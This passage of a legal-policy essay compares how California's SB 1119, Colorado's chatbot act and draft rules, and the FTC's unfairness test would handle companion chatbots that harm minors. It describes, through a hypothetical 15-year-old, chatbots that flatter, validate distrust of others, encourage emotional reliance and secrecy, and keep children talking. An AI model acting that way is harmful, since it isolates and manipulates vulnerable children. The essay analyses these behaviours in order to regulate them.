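Suppose a chatbot praises a 15-year-old's plan to skip a party and keep chatting. The praise validates a desire, and if the company's tests show that such replies keep teenagers online longer, it may well meet the engagement requirement. A prosecutor would still have to show that the praise was likely to distort the teenager's decision and not just please them. Some evidence suggests that flattering chatbots can distort decisions. In a 2026 *Science* study that the committee cites, Cheng and colleagues found that even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.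 That is useful evidence about sycophancy in general, but it wouldn't prove how a specific reply affected a child.

### Objections and the sponsors' answers

The industry coalition accepted that three of the four covered harms followed familiar legal standards. It objected to the fourth, psychological harm to a "reasonable child". In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the coalition argued that this standard was "nearly impossible to interpret or implement" because children differ so much in development and resilience. The bill counts both a 6-year-old and a 17-year-old as children. Courts have some experience with a similar standard, since they may compare a child who causes an accident with a reasonable child of the same age, but it is harder to say how much distress a reasonable child can bear.

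Some child advocates thought the same definition was too weak. In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that California shouldn't limit itself to protecting children from severe harm, and that a good law would ban emotional manipulation outright. Legislators tied the privacy and discrimination harms to existing law, as the industry coalition had recommended. They kept the terms "severe" and "reasonable child" in the definition.

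The coalition also called "sycophantic" a pejorative term with a subjective definition. Another industry group, the American Innovators Network, found it too vague to comply with and raised a free speech objection. Committee staff pointed out that the second step took its wording from California's privacy law, which uses it to define "dark patterns", or manipulative interface designs. This partly answers the charge of vagueness, because companies already have to understand those words. But manipulation is easier to recognise in a hidden cancel button than in a sympathetic reply. The staff also suggested that the author clarify the definition.

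One supporter, the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, argued more directly that training rewards chatbots for affirming what people believe, whether or not this benefits them, and called sycophancy a "curated design choice". If that is right, a legislature has good reason to address sycophancy even though its boundary is hard to draw.

TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to the bill's fixed time limits, which by default stopped a child after an hour of continuous use and two hours in a day. It argued that limits suited to a companion app made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork, and that operators should tailor safeguards through their own risk assessments. The industry therefore wanted companies to set time limits, although it wanted the Legislature to define sycophancy.

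The sponsors kept the limits but let parents change them. Padilla's case for the bill helps explain why they kept them. He says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) that companion chatbots capture young people's attention "at the expense of their real-world relationships". If time away from other people is part of the harm, limiting time on chatbots is a fairly direct remedy. But a student with no linked parent account can't lift the limit, even during exams.

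TechNet also complained that SB 1119 duplicated SB 243 and sometimes conflicted with it. The sponsors resolved much of the overlap and conflict by repealing SB 243's special rules for minors. They had a weaker answer to TechNet's point that nobody yet knew whether SB 243 worked. Operators don't have to begin filing annual reports with the state under that law until July 2027, and legislators replaced its rules for minors less than nine months after those rules took effect.

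### What changed before the bill became law

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, is more specific than the June version in some places and gentler on operators in many others.

| Subject | June 2026 text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered harms | Four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Agreement and flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
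| Listed outputs | Measures that prevent them | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Risks the operator must reduce | Any child safety risk | Risks identified in its own assessment |
| Alerts to a linked parent account | Within 12 hours, for a substantial risk of any covered harm | As soon as practicable, for an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; direct access to a crisis line can replace the alert |
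| Attorney general's rules | Required for audits | None |
| Lawsuits by children | For any violation, with punitive damages | For breaches of certain safeguards, without punitive damages; emotional harm must be serious |

The coalition got most of what it wanted on sycophancy. Legislators replaced that item with five narrower ones, which lengthened the list from ten items to fourteen. Operators must try to prevent a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls. These behaviors are easier to test for than damage to a child's autonomy, though somebody still has to judge when praise becomes excessive.

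On August 17, legislators added to the bill a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor, and a general power for the attorney general to write rules under the law. They removed both on August 28. On the same dates, they added and removed an item against expressing emotional attachment to a child, although the teachers' union CFT and two advocacy groups had asked for a ban on simulated affection.

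The final votes took place three days later. Voters can't tell from those votes which members wanted the general duty removed. Legislators therefore answer for the law as a whole more than for any one definition in it.

### The distressed teenager under the enacted law

If the 15-year-old's case arose after the main duties begin in July 2027, much would depend on the chatbot's reply that it would always be there to listen. That probably counts as encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The operator could argue that offering to listen doesn't encourage reliance, and a court would have to decide.

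Most of the other damaging replies fall outside the list. Agreeing that the teenager can trust nobody at school is not praise or flattery. It might discourage them from talking to a school counsellor, but the relevant item covers only health and safety concerns. No item covers encouraging a child to withdraw from friends, although the sponsors told the Assembly committee that their proposal would address isolation.

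The June text might have done slightly better, because its ban on sycophancy could apply to agreement as well as praise. But the ban covered validation of "preferences or desires", and the operator's lawyer would surely have pointed out that distrust of classmates is a belief.

The June text would have made each prohibited output a separate violation, but the enacted law requires only reasonable measures, so even a clearly prohibited reply wouldn't prove that the operator broke the law. The parents would have to show that the operator's measures fell short, that this harmed the teenager, and that the result was "serious emotional distress". A public prosecutor could seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation without proving that kind of distress.

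The default settings would probably help more than the list of outputs. The teenager would reach the daily limit after two hours, and the chatbot couldn't carry memories from earlier conversations into new ones unless a parent allowed it. These limits apply without anyone having to diagnose dependence. The operator wouldn't have to alert the parents, however, because there was no imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Under the June text, it might have had to if their account was linked and the teenager's use showed a substantial risk of severe psychological harm.

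### How a list covers too much and too little

Legislators care about results such as dependence and distress, but a list of outputs can only cover behaviour that tends to produce them, so it never matches the harm exactly. Lawyers call a law overinclusive when it catches harmless behaviour and underinclusive when it misses harmful behaviour, and one item on a list can be both.

The item on emotional support is an example. A child with a violent parent may have nobody else to talk to at two in the morning. A chatbot that tells the child to keep talking to it until they can reach someone safe arguably encourages reliance, though a kind adult might say the same. The law does protect "age-appropriate information or resources" about abuse and neglect, but the August 17 version protected "information or support", and legislators replaced "support" with "resources" on August 28. A chatbot that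 never invites reliance but is agreeable and available all night could make another child just as dependent without breaking the rule.

Other items have similar problems. The industry coalition complained that the ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child didn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. The ban might cover a chatbot that suggests ice for a sprained ankle, but it wouldn't cover one that gives terrible advice about a friendship. A chatbot can also do serious damage in half an hour, well within the two-hour limit.

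Overinclusive rules can also lead companies to shut children out. Eichen and Leong note that an operator can avoid nearly all of SB 1119's new duties by identifying and excluding minors. Newsom feared that AB 1064 might ban children from chatbots. SB 1119 doesn't, but some companies may decide that excluding them is cheaper than complying.

Narrowing an item usually excludes some harmful conduct along with the harmless. If the emotional support item applied only when a chatbot told a child to avoid human help, it would no longer cover the chatbot that comforts an abused child, but it would also exclude the one that promises the 15-year-old it will always be there.

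Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving parts of a list open. SB 1119 defines disordered eating by "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines", so the definition can change without another bill. But this lets people outside the legislature decide part of what the law means. The bill's age checks also rely on outside decisions. Eichen and Leong explain that when a device's age signal can't establish a user's age, the attorney general's regulations under an earlier social media law will set the standard.

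The general duty that legislators removed in August could have covered a chatbot that isolated a teenager from friends, even though no listed item mentions friends. But, like any standard, it would have given operators less notice of what the law required and left more for the courts to decide. Without that duty, whether an operator must address a harm missing from the list depends mainly on its own risk assessment. The operator must evaluate severe psychological harm, but it has to reduce only the risks that its assessment identifies. For the 15-year-old, the company therefore makes the first judgment about whether losing touch with friends is serious enough to prevent.

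## The case for letting an official decide by rule

SB 1119 leaves most risks outside its list to each operator's assessment. A legislature could instead give that judgment to a public official. Legislators would set the goal, such as protecting children from emotional dependence on chatbots, and the official would write the list of behaviours to prevent and keep it current. Colorado is trying a version of this with HB 26-1263, its 2026 chatbot act.

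### Why an official might be the right decider

Even if legislators should decide whether to protect children from emotional dependence, the question of which replies make a child dependent is more factual, and the answer will change as the products do. A company might release a voice companion in 2028 that calls children at bedtime and sounds hurt when they don't answer. If no item on California's list covered this, legislators would have to pass another bill. An official with power to update the list could propose a new item, take comments on it and adopt it.

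An official also earns nothing from the hours a teenager spends with a chatbot, whereas a company that defines unhealthy use is judging its own product. And an official can demand evidence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general's staff drafted, would give operators 30 days to hand over the records behind anything in their annual reports.

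The rulemaking procedure is also public. Anyone could comment in writing on Colorado's draft or speak at the hearing, even without registering, and under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) the comments and the recording go into a public record. The attorney general had to publish the rules' legal basis and purpose. California's legislators, by contrast, could drop the general duty from SB 1119 without publishing a reason.

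A company that thinks the final rules go beyond the statute can ask a court to strike them down. Colorado's legislature can also block rules, because new ones expire on a fixed date in May unless legislators pass a bill to continue them. Legislators pass one every year and use it to drop rules that their lawyers think exceed the official's authority.

This argument depends on the legislature having settled the goal. Voters rarely choose an attorney general because of chatbots, but that hardly matters if the official is working out details. If legislators have described a harm only vaguely, however, the official must decide how much isolation to accept in exchange for the comfort a chatbot gives a lonely teenager, with a weaker mandate than the legislators had.

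### What Colorado's legislature handed over

The final version of Colorado's HB 26-1263 passed the House 42 to 22 and the Senate 24 to 11, according to the Colorado General Assembly, so it was far more contested than SB 1119. The governor signed it on May 29, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Legislators changed the duty on emotional dependence after introducing the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service*, as introduced in February, required operators to take reasonable measures to prevent any "statement that simulates emotional dependence". Its three examples were a claim to be human or sentient, romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor.

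The duty in the act is wider. As the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* restates it, operators must take reasonable measures against responses that simulate either emotional dependence or "isolation from real-world supports", and the duty extends to "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" such responses. The word "optimizing" seems to reach the way a company trains its model, and isolation is much closer to the 15-year-old's trouble than romantic innuendo is. (The General Assembly's summary mentions only "technically feasible measures". The attorney general's office reads the act as requiring those against sexual content, and "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence.)

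"Simulates" doesn't fit this harm well. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that pretends to need the child, but not the 15-year-old's real dependence on the chatbot. Legislators presumably meant to cover both, but someone had to make that explicit.

The Colorado Attorney General's office says the act does not require it to write rules, and that it chose to do so because rules would make companies' obligations clearer. The passage of the act that the office quotes as leaving something for the attorney general to determine concerns annual reports, which must include "any additional metrics necessary to determine the efficacy and reliability" of safeguards.

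For everything else, the office relies on general grants of power. The chatbot act is in part 17 of Colorado's consumer protection statute. The statute lets the attorney general make "such rules as may be necessary to administer" its provisions, and part 17 has two grants of its own, one for rules "implementing and enforcing" the part and another for rules needed to "implement and clarify" it. The office claimed discretionary power "over the entirety of section 17" in the paper that opened the process in June, the Colorado Department of Law's *ADMT Chatbot Pre Rulemaking Considerations Document* (2026).

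Colorado's legislators named a harm, but an official's power to define it came mostly from where they placed the act in state law. These grants of power cover a broad range of subjects but authorize only modest actions, such as clarifying. Listing examples of isolation is clarifying, but a rule that used the same words to ban a quite different behaviour would be harder to defend.

### What the August draft adds

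To decide whether an operator's measures against emotional dependence are reasonable, the attorney general's office would consider, among other things, whether the operator had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The Colorado Department of Law names six behaviours for those tests:

- suggesting that the child is talking to a human
- claiming to be in an adult-minor romance
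- encouraging the child to withdraw from parents or other trusted adults, or to put the chatbot ahead of real-world support
- encouraging the child to keep the conversations secret
- presenting itself as the child's main or preferred relationship, or as uniquely able to understand or care for them
- using loneliness, abandonment, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

The last item covers chatbots that pretend to need the child, while the third and fifth cover children who become dependent on the chatbot. The draft therefore settles the ambiguity in "simulates" by including both meanings. One line of the draft says operators should monitor for responses that "stimulate" emotional dependence, which is almost certainly a slip but describes the harm more accurately than the statute's wording.

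Other parts of the draft turn general duties into more specific ones.

| Subject | HB 26-1263 | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence and isolation | Reasonable measures to prevent responses that simulate them | Office considers tests for six named behaviours, monitoring and prompt fixes |
| Sexual content | Technically feasible measures | Office considers what competitors already do, and whether the operator could have withheld the product |
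| Engagement rewards | No points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement | Badges, login streaks and extra features can count as rewards |
| Memory | Tools to control it | Off by default for minors |
| Age | Commercially reasonable or generally accepted ways to estimate it | A user's own statement is not enough; an official ID cannot be the only option |

The lists of factors clarify how the office will read vague words. The memory default looks more like a new duty, because a company could offer a child an easy way to turn memory off and still break the rule by having it on by default. It is probably a good rule, but in California, legislators rather than an official enacted a similar one.

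The six behaviours are also less rule-like than they look, because the draft lists them as factors the office will consider rather than banning them outright. The factors are expressly "not limited to" those listed, so an operator that passes tests on all six has good evidence in its favour but no guarantee, since the office could point to a seventh behaviour. This keeps the draft flexible, but it is also why a company might prefer California's closed list.

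The draft partly addresses the parents' complaint that words such as "reasonable measures" leave too much to technology companies. Operators would still choose their safeguards, but the office would tell them what to test for. On sexual content, the draft goes further by counting not releasing the chatbot as one of the alternatives. A company that said no filter could solve the problem would have to explain why it had released the product anyway.

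### What the commenters wanted

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sent its suggestions on July 13, four weeks before the draft appeared. NetChoice (2026) objected on free speech grounds that emotional dependence was a "blatantly content-based" standard, and asked the office to define it narrowly by conduct. It proposed covering outputs that "discourage a minor's real-world relationships, claim exclusivity, or penalize disengagement". It wanted to distinguish these from ordinary memory, personalisation and responsiveness, which customers expect.

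Three of the draft's six behaviours closely match that proposal. The office may not have taken them from NetChoice, since child advocates complain about the same behaviours, but the overlap suggests that industry and regulators can agree on the clearest cases once someone asks them to be specific. NetChoice had also asked the office to judge companies by their own testing and documentation, and the draft relies heavily on both. The office rejected NetChoice's request on age, which was to accept a user's own statement unless the company wilfully ignored contrary information.

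In *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data privacy, mostly asked the office to clarify exemptions, such as the one for chatbots on a "narrow and discrete topic". It also asked the office to keep age estimation flexible. The draft partly meets both requests. It restricts the exemption to limited tasks, such as answering a billing question, and denies it to any menu-based or scripted chatbot that can hold a conversation about suicide. It also lets operators choose among several ways of estimating age.

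The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research group, wanted more ambitious rules. With the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, EPIC (2026) urged the attorney general to use the rules to close "some of the loopholes in the legislative text".

Business groups would call that rewriting the law, and this is the main disagreement about this kind of power. A gap in a statute may be an oversight, in which case an official who fills it is doing what legislators wanted. But legislators may also have left the gap to get the bill passed. California's legislators deliberately removed the ban on "excessively sycophantic" responses from SB 1119. If an attorney general had restored it under a general rulemaking power, supporters could have argued, perhaps correctly, that this served the law's purpose, but it would also have undone a bargain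 the legislature had just made.

### The interim draft and the October hearing

The office revised its proposal before the hearing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded to a version dated October 6 on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation. He welcomed several changes but complained that parts of the text still went beyond the statute.

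His clearest example of a change comes from the other law in the same package, which covers automated decisions about things such as jobs and housing. That law applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision. In August the office published two possible definitions of that phrase and asked which to adopt. Under the first, a system's output counted unless its effect was trivial. Under the second, it might not count if independent factors had played a significantly larger role. The October draft used the second, which the Chamber preferred. An official had changed a definition after public argument, and anyone can compare the versions and see that business got the narrower one.

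Companies had also asked for more time. The October draft kept the effective date of January 1, 2027. In a cover letter, the office said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies were adjusting. Crenshaw objected that such a statement doesn't bind the office later and doesn't explain what counts as egregious. He asked for a year's delay or, failing that, for the promise to go into the rules themselves. His complaint is reasonable, because an official who both writes the rules and chooses whom to pursue can enforce a strict text leniently without amending it, and can return to strict enforcement just as easily.

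At the October 26 hearing, technology, banking and other industry groups pressed the attorney general to reconsider, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. They were worried about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws. A lawyer from EPIC also testified. In its account of the hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules on automated decisions a positive step, but warned that many of them would let companies using these systems keep avoiding responsibility.

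The comment period was due to close that night unless the hearing ran on, leaving the office about two months to write the final text. The law on automated decisions requires the attorney general to adopt rules before January 1. The chatbot rules have no deadline of their own, but they are in the same document.

Attorney General Phil Weiser was also the Democratic candidate for governor at the time. Wilson reported that two weeks before the hearing, Weiser appeared with parents who wanted the legislature to pass a stronger chatbot law the following year. Some protections require a new statute, however much an attorney general sympathises.

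### The distressed teenager under the draft

The 15-year-old has a better case under Colorado's August draft than under California's SB 1119, whose list doesn't include withdrawing from friends. Colorado's office would ask whether the operator had tested its chatbot for encouraging a child to put it ahead of "real-world supports", which surely include friends.

The chatbot agreed that nobody at school could be trusted, including teachers and counsellors, and then promised always to be there. Together, the two replies come close to presenting the chatbot as the only one the teenager can rely on. The operator's lawyer would answer that the teenager brought up the distrust and that the chatbot never told anyone to stop seeing friends. But the office would be judging the operator's measures as a whole, so it wouldn't have to win an argument about one reply.

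An operator might have tested its model with a fictional child who asks, "Should I stop talking to my parents?" Most current models would probably pass. The damage in this case came from two months of agreement, which a single test question can't reveal. The office could argue that a realistic scenario must last longer than one exchange. The draft supports this argument because it would require operators to explain in their annual reports how their protections for minors account for risks that "accumulate over time".

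The six behaviours do not include constant agreement. The draft lists sycophancy elsewhere, among the factors for deciding whether a product is "designed to simulate emotional companionship" and so whether certain exemptions are available. The office would ask whether the company had promoted or failed to address sycophantic behaviour and "continual validation". Flattering users could therefore help bring a chatbot under the act, but its operator would not then have to test for flattery by name. The list of factors is open, so the office could raise it anyway. If its staff think that agreement is what causes dependence, they would do better to add it to the six behaviours.

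The draft's default settings would help less than California's. The chatbot would start with its memory off, but the teenager could turn it on because Colorado's act gives minors a tool to control memory. In California, a parent has to turn it on. The draft also has nothing like SB 1119's two-hour daily limit.

### How much to hand over

Colorado's arrangement falls somewhere in the middle of the range of rulemaking power a legislature can give an official. The smallest grant, like the one for audit rules in SB 1119's June text, lets an official decide how to check compliance but not what counts as harm. Even that power has some influence over which harms are found, since an auditor who has to read months of conversation will find dependence that an auditor sampling single replies will miss.

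California's legislators struck from SB 53 a power that would have let an official redefine "large developer". As the cost of training a powerful model changed, the official could have brought more or fewer companies under the law, which requires planning for catastrophic risks. The official could not have changed the legislature's definition of a catastrophe. Under the enacted law, a state department only recommends changes to such definitions, and the legislature has to make them.

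Colorado's attorney general can do more than that, because saying what "emotional dependence" covers affects which behaviours companies must prevent. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a proposed law, would go further by letting an official update what the law covers. The difference matters most for harms that nobody foresaw. Colorado's office can treat a new trick for keeping children online as a form of emotional dependence if the term can be read that broadly. An official with the power to update the law wouldn't have to rely on a broad reading. The drawback is that companies and voters can't tell from the statute what it will require in five years.

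The first version of California's AB 1064 would have delegated even more, by creating a state board to sort AI products for children by level of risk, with a ban on the riskiest category. The board could have looked at a companion chatbot as a whole and concluded that it isolates children, without having to point to any one sentence. This might have been the best design for the 15-year-old, because no single reply explains what happened. It also leaves legislators the least to decide, since the board would have chosen which products children could use. Legislators dropped the board before the bill reached the governor.

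An official can also decide case by case, without a list, as the FTC does when it accuses a company of an unfair practice.

### Two foreign models

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a tightly limited power to expand the list of "high-risk" AI uses, which are subject to heavier duties. An annex to the act lists these uses under eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of those areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already listed.

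The Commission must also weigh criteria that include how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether the people affected are vulnerable because of their age, how reversible the result is, and what benefits the system brings. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an addition within three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to make additions.

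Several of those criteria fit the 15-year-old's case well, but the first condition isn't met. None of the eight areas covers companionship, so the Commission could not add companion chatbots under Article 7 even with overwhelming evidence that they isolate teenagers at home. It could perhaps add a tutoring chatbot that does the same thing to pupils, since education is on the list. When a law limits an official to listed subjects, legislators have to guess in advance where the harms will turn up, and the EU's list took shape before companion chatbots were a large political issue.

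Australia limits its official's power through procedure instead. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their own sectors and submit them to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent official. If a code gives the public appropriate safeguards, the Commissioner can register it, which makes it enforceable. If it doesn't, the Commissioner can write a binding standard to replace it. Either house of parliament can veto that standard.

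The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has carried out this threat. In 2023 she rejected two draft codes on illegal material and then wrote standards herself, which came into force in December 2024. In 2025 she registered further industry codes, which require companion chatbots to keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children.

The Australian model makes good use of what companies know, because they write the first draft and have a strong reason to write a decent one. California's SB 53 also starts from documents that companies write, but no official there can reject a weak framework and impose a better one. Australia's codes, like many American statutes, are limited by their focus on kinds of material, such as pornography or encouragement of suicide. The conversations in the 15-year-old's case contained neither.

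### The legal limits

Courts in the United States restrict how much lawmaking power a legislature can give away. Under *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), Congress must give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is very easy to meet. The Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only in 1935, and in 2001 it accepted an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Some justices have wanted a stricter test, but a majority kept this one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A federal law directing an agency to prevent emotional dependence in children would almost certainly pass.

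State constitutions also limit how much power a legislature can delegate, and some state courts enforce those limits more strictly than federal courts do. In 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor issue "reasonable" and "necessary" emergency orders, because the majority thought those words gave almost no guidance. A law that let an attorney general ban any "unreasonable" chatbot behaviour might face the same objection in Michigan.

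New York's highest court applied a related doctrine in 2014, when it struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The city's health board had expertise in obesity and a broad mandate to protect health, but the court found that the board had made its own trade-off between health, cost and personal choice without guidance from legislators. Deciding how much a teenager may rely on a chatbot for comfort involves a similar trade-off.

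Colorado's test for delegating power is less strict. In *Cottrell v. City and County of Denver* (1981), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should consider the standards and safeguards in the statute together with those the agency supplies. Detailed rules and a public hearing therefore count in the attorney general's favour. HB 26-1263 also gives much more guidance than Michigan's governor had, because it names the harm and the people it protects.

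A valid grant of power doesn't settle who has the last word on what the statute means. For forty years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Federal judges must now find the best reading themselves, and the agency's view can persuade them but doesn't bind them. Under the ruling, a statute can still give an agency the job of defining a term, in which case judges check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

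*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't control how Colorado's courts read state statutes. The state's Supreme Court had already taken a similar position in *Nieto v. Clark's Market* (2021), which held that an agency's interpretation deserves consideration but is not binding. So if an operator challenged the chatbot rules, a judge could decide afresh what it means to simulate emotional dependence. The judge would probably uphold the rules on most of the six behaviours, since a chatbot that tells a child to keep secrets from adults, for example, is isolating that child on any ordinary reading. The memory default would be more open to challenge, because the act requires a tool and the rule goes further by dictating how the company must set it.

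Legislators could avoid much of this uncertainty by adding one sentence to a bill. If HB 26-1263 had required the attorney general to define "emotional dependence" and to revise the definition as evidence came in, a judge would have much less reason to interpret the term independently. Legislators would need to be just as explicit about the purpose and limits of the power, because the stricter state courts object to clear grants of power that have no limits.

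## An official deciding case by case: the FTC's unfairness test

Colorado's attorney general had a named harm to work from, while the FTC has the word "unfair". For most of its history, the agency has worked out what the word covers by accusing one company at a time.

### A ban without a list

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" without listing any. The legislators who settled the final text said that defining them all would be "an endless task". According to the FTC (1980), they reasoned that any list would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Congress therefore let the agency decide which methods were unfair and let courts review its decisions.

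The 1914 ban applied only where competing businesses were harmed. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order against the seller of a supposed obesity cure because the FTC hadn't shown any such harm. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers directly, but again it didn't list the practices it meant. The Court had already accepted in *Raladam* that the meaning of such words would have to be worked out through a "gradual process of judicial inclusion and exclusion".

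An open-ended ban is useful against harms that nobody has foreseen. J. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives the example of a man who registered about 6,000 misspelled versions of popular web addresses. Anyone who mistyped an address reached a page that opened more advertising windows each time they closed one, and some people needed twenty minutes to escape. The FTC could sue him without waiting for Congress to hear about the trick. It could likewise act against a voice companion that sounded hurt when a child missed its bedtime call, even if no state's list covered that behavior.

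### How the power grew and Congress cut it back

The FTC rarely distinguished unfair practices from deceptive ones until 1964, when it named three factors it would consider in a rule about cigarette advertising: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. In *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972), a case about trading stamps, the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC but quoted these factors with apparent approval. The agency took this to mean that any one factor was enough to make a practice unfair. On that reading, it could ban a practice as immoral without asking whether consumers would be better off.

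In 1978 the FTC's staff proposed banning television advertising to children too young to understand that advertisements are meant to sell them something, and advertising of the most sugary foods to somewhat older children. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that the FTC could also use unfairness against polluters and tax cheats. A *Washington Post* editorial called the agency the "National Nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which closed the agency for several days, and then restricted its power to base advertising rules on unfairness. Congress didn't reauthorise the FTC for fourteen years.

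Beales presents this history as a warning about officials who legislate their own values. A parent might disagree, because the proposal addressed a real weakness in young children and its opponents included companies selling them cereal. The FTC lost much of its power after it tried to protect children from persuasive commercial messages, and people now want regulators of companion chatbots to do something uncomfortably similar.

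In December 1980 all five FTC commissioners signed a letter to two senators that made consumer injury the main question in deciding whether a practice is unfair. In the letter, now known as the Unfairness Statement, they dropped immorality as a separate ground and said they would use public policy mostly as evidence of injury. Congress wrote a version of this test into law in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The agency may consider public policy, but not as "a primary basis" for its decision. So it could cite twelve states' chatbot laws as evidence that dependence harms children, but it would still have to prove the injury.

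### Whether the injury is substantial

Suppose the 15-year-old's chatbot has 2 million users under 18, and that each year it causes serious psychological injury, such as depression requiring hospital treatment, in one in 10,000 of them. That makes 200 injured children a year. (These figures, and the costs below, are invented.)

The low rate wouldn't necessarily defeat the case. The commissioners wrote in 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. The commission later applied the test to Orkin, a pest control company that had broken 207,000 contracts by raising each customer's annual fee by about $7.

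A closer comparison is *International Harvester* (1984), about tractors that could spray out hot fuel and catch fire. The accident rate was below 0.001%, less than a tenth of the rate in the chatbot example. The FTC decided that the company hadn't deceived anyone, because a tractor that safe was still fit for use. But the FTC also found that the company had acted unfairly by not warning farmers, because the injuries were severe, a warning cost very little and farmers had no other way to find out.

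The kind of injury is a bigger problem. The Unfairness Statement treats money and physical safety as the usual concerns, and says that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The commissioners had in mind an advertisement that offends some viewers. In a footnote, they left room for emotional harm to count in an extreme case with a clear tangible injury, and cited the federal law against harassing debtors with late-night calls. In 1993, the year before Congress wrote the test into law, a Senate committee reported that emotional harm alone was not meant to make a practice unfair.

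The FTC has since tested this limit. In 2022 it accused Epic Games of acting unfairly by leaving voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers playing *Fortnite*. Strangers had bullied and threatened some of them. In 2024 it accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app, of unfairly marketing itself to minors despite the risk of cyberbullying. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, supported the NGL case but wrote that the law doesn't ban all marketing of anonymous messaging apps to teenagers. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether this kind of distress counts.

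The 200 children in the example have a diagnosable illness, which the FTC could treat as an injury to health. The 15-year-old has stopped confiding in their parents and answering friends, but has no diagnosis. The company's lawyers would call this teenager's harm emotional and subjective. FTC lawyers would have good reason to build their case around the hospital records and leave the teenager out.

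They would also have to prove that the chatbot caused the illness. In government surveys, more than one in ten American teenagers report a major depressive episode in the past year, so over 200,000 of these 2 million users would probably have one anyway. An extra 200 would be too few to notice in the totals. The FTC would need transcripts, medical histories and ideally an experiment comparing versions of the chatbot, which the company is best placed to run.

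### Whether the teenager could have avoided it

The commissioners wrote in 1980 that they normally expect consumers to compare products and avoid bad ones. They step in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. Their examples include a furnace company whose workers took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought something, and a dance studio whose sales teams wouldn't let a customer leave the room without signing a contract. They also cited the promotion of fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients, whom they considered highly susceptible to undue influence.

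A company can obstruct consumers' choices without deceiving or coercing them. In 1984 the FTC banned several terms in consumer loan contracts, including some that let a lender take a borrower's wages without first going to court. Lenders argued that the agency couldn't intervene without deceit, coercion or hidden information. The D.C. Circuit (1985), the federal appeals court that heard their challenge, upheld the rule. Borrowers could read the terms, but they had little chance of bargaining over them or finding a lender that didn't use them.

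The chatbot company would say that the teenager could have closed the app, used another chatbot or talked to a friend, and that the parents could have set controls. Beales offers a principle that supports this kind of argument. He says that fast food and fast cars cause plenty of harm, but that the FTC should respect the choices of informed consumers, and that if any institution overrules them, it should be Congress.

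The FTC could answer that the teenager wasn't informed. They saw only the reply that agreed with them, not the franker one that a differently trained model would have given, and they couldn't tell from the screen that the chatbot agreed with everyone. By the time the harm was visible, their desire to keep talking was part of the harm. This answer is good for a distressed 15-year-old but would be weaker for a 17-year-old who had read about sycophancy and kept using the chatbot.

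It also matters whether the law expects the child or the parents to avoid the harm. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had unfairly billed parents for in-app purchases their children made without permission. Amazon offered parental controls, but many parents didn't know that a "free" app could charge them. The parents of the 15-year-old are worse off in one respect, because they can't discover dependence on a chatbot from a credit card statement, as Amazon's customers could discover the charges.

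Some scholars fault the test for focusing on consumer choice. Herrine would reinterpret injury, avoidability and balancing as parts of a law against domination. On that view, a company's power over a dependent child would presumably matter more than whether the child could in theory have logged off.

### Whether the benefits outweigh it

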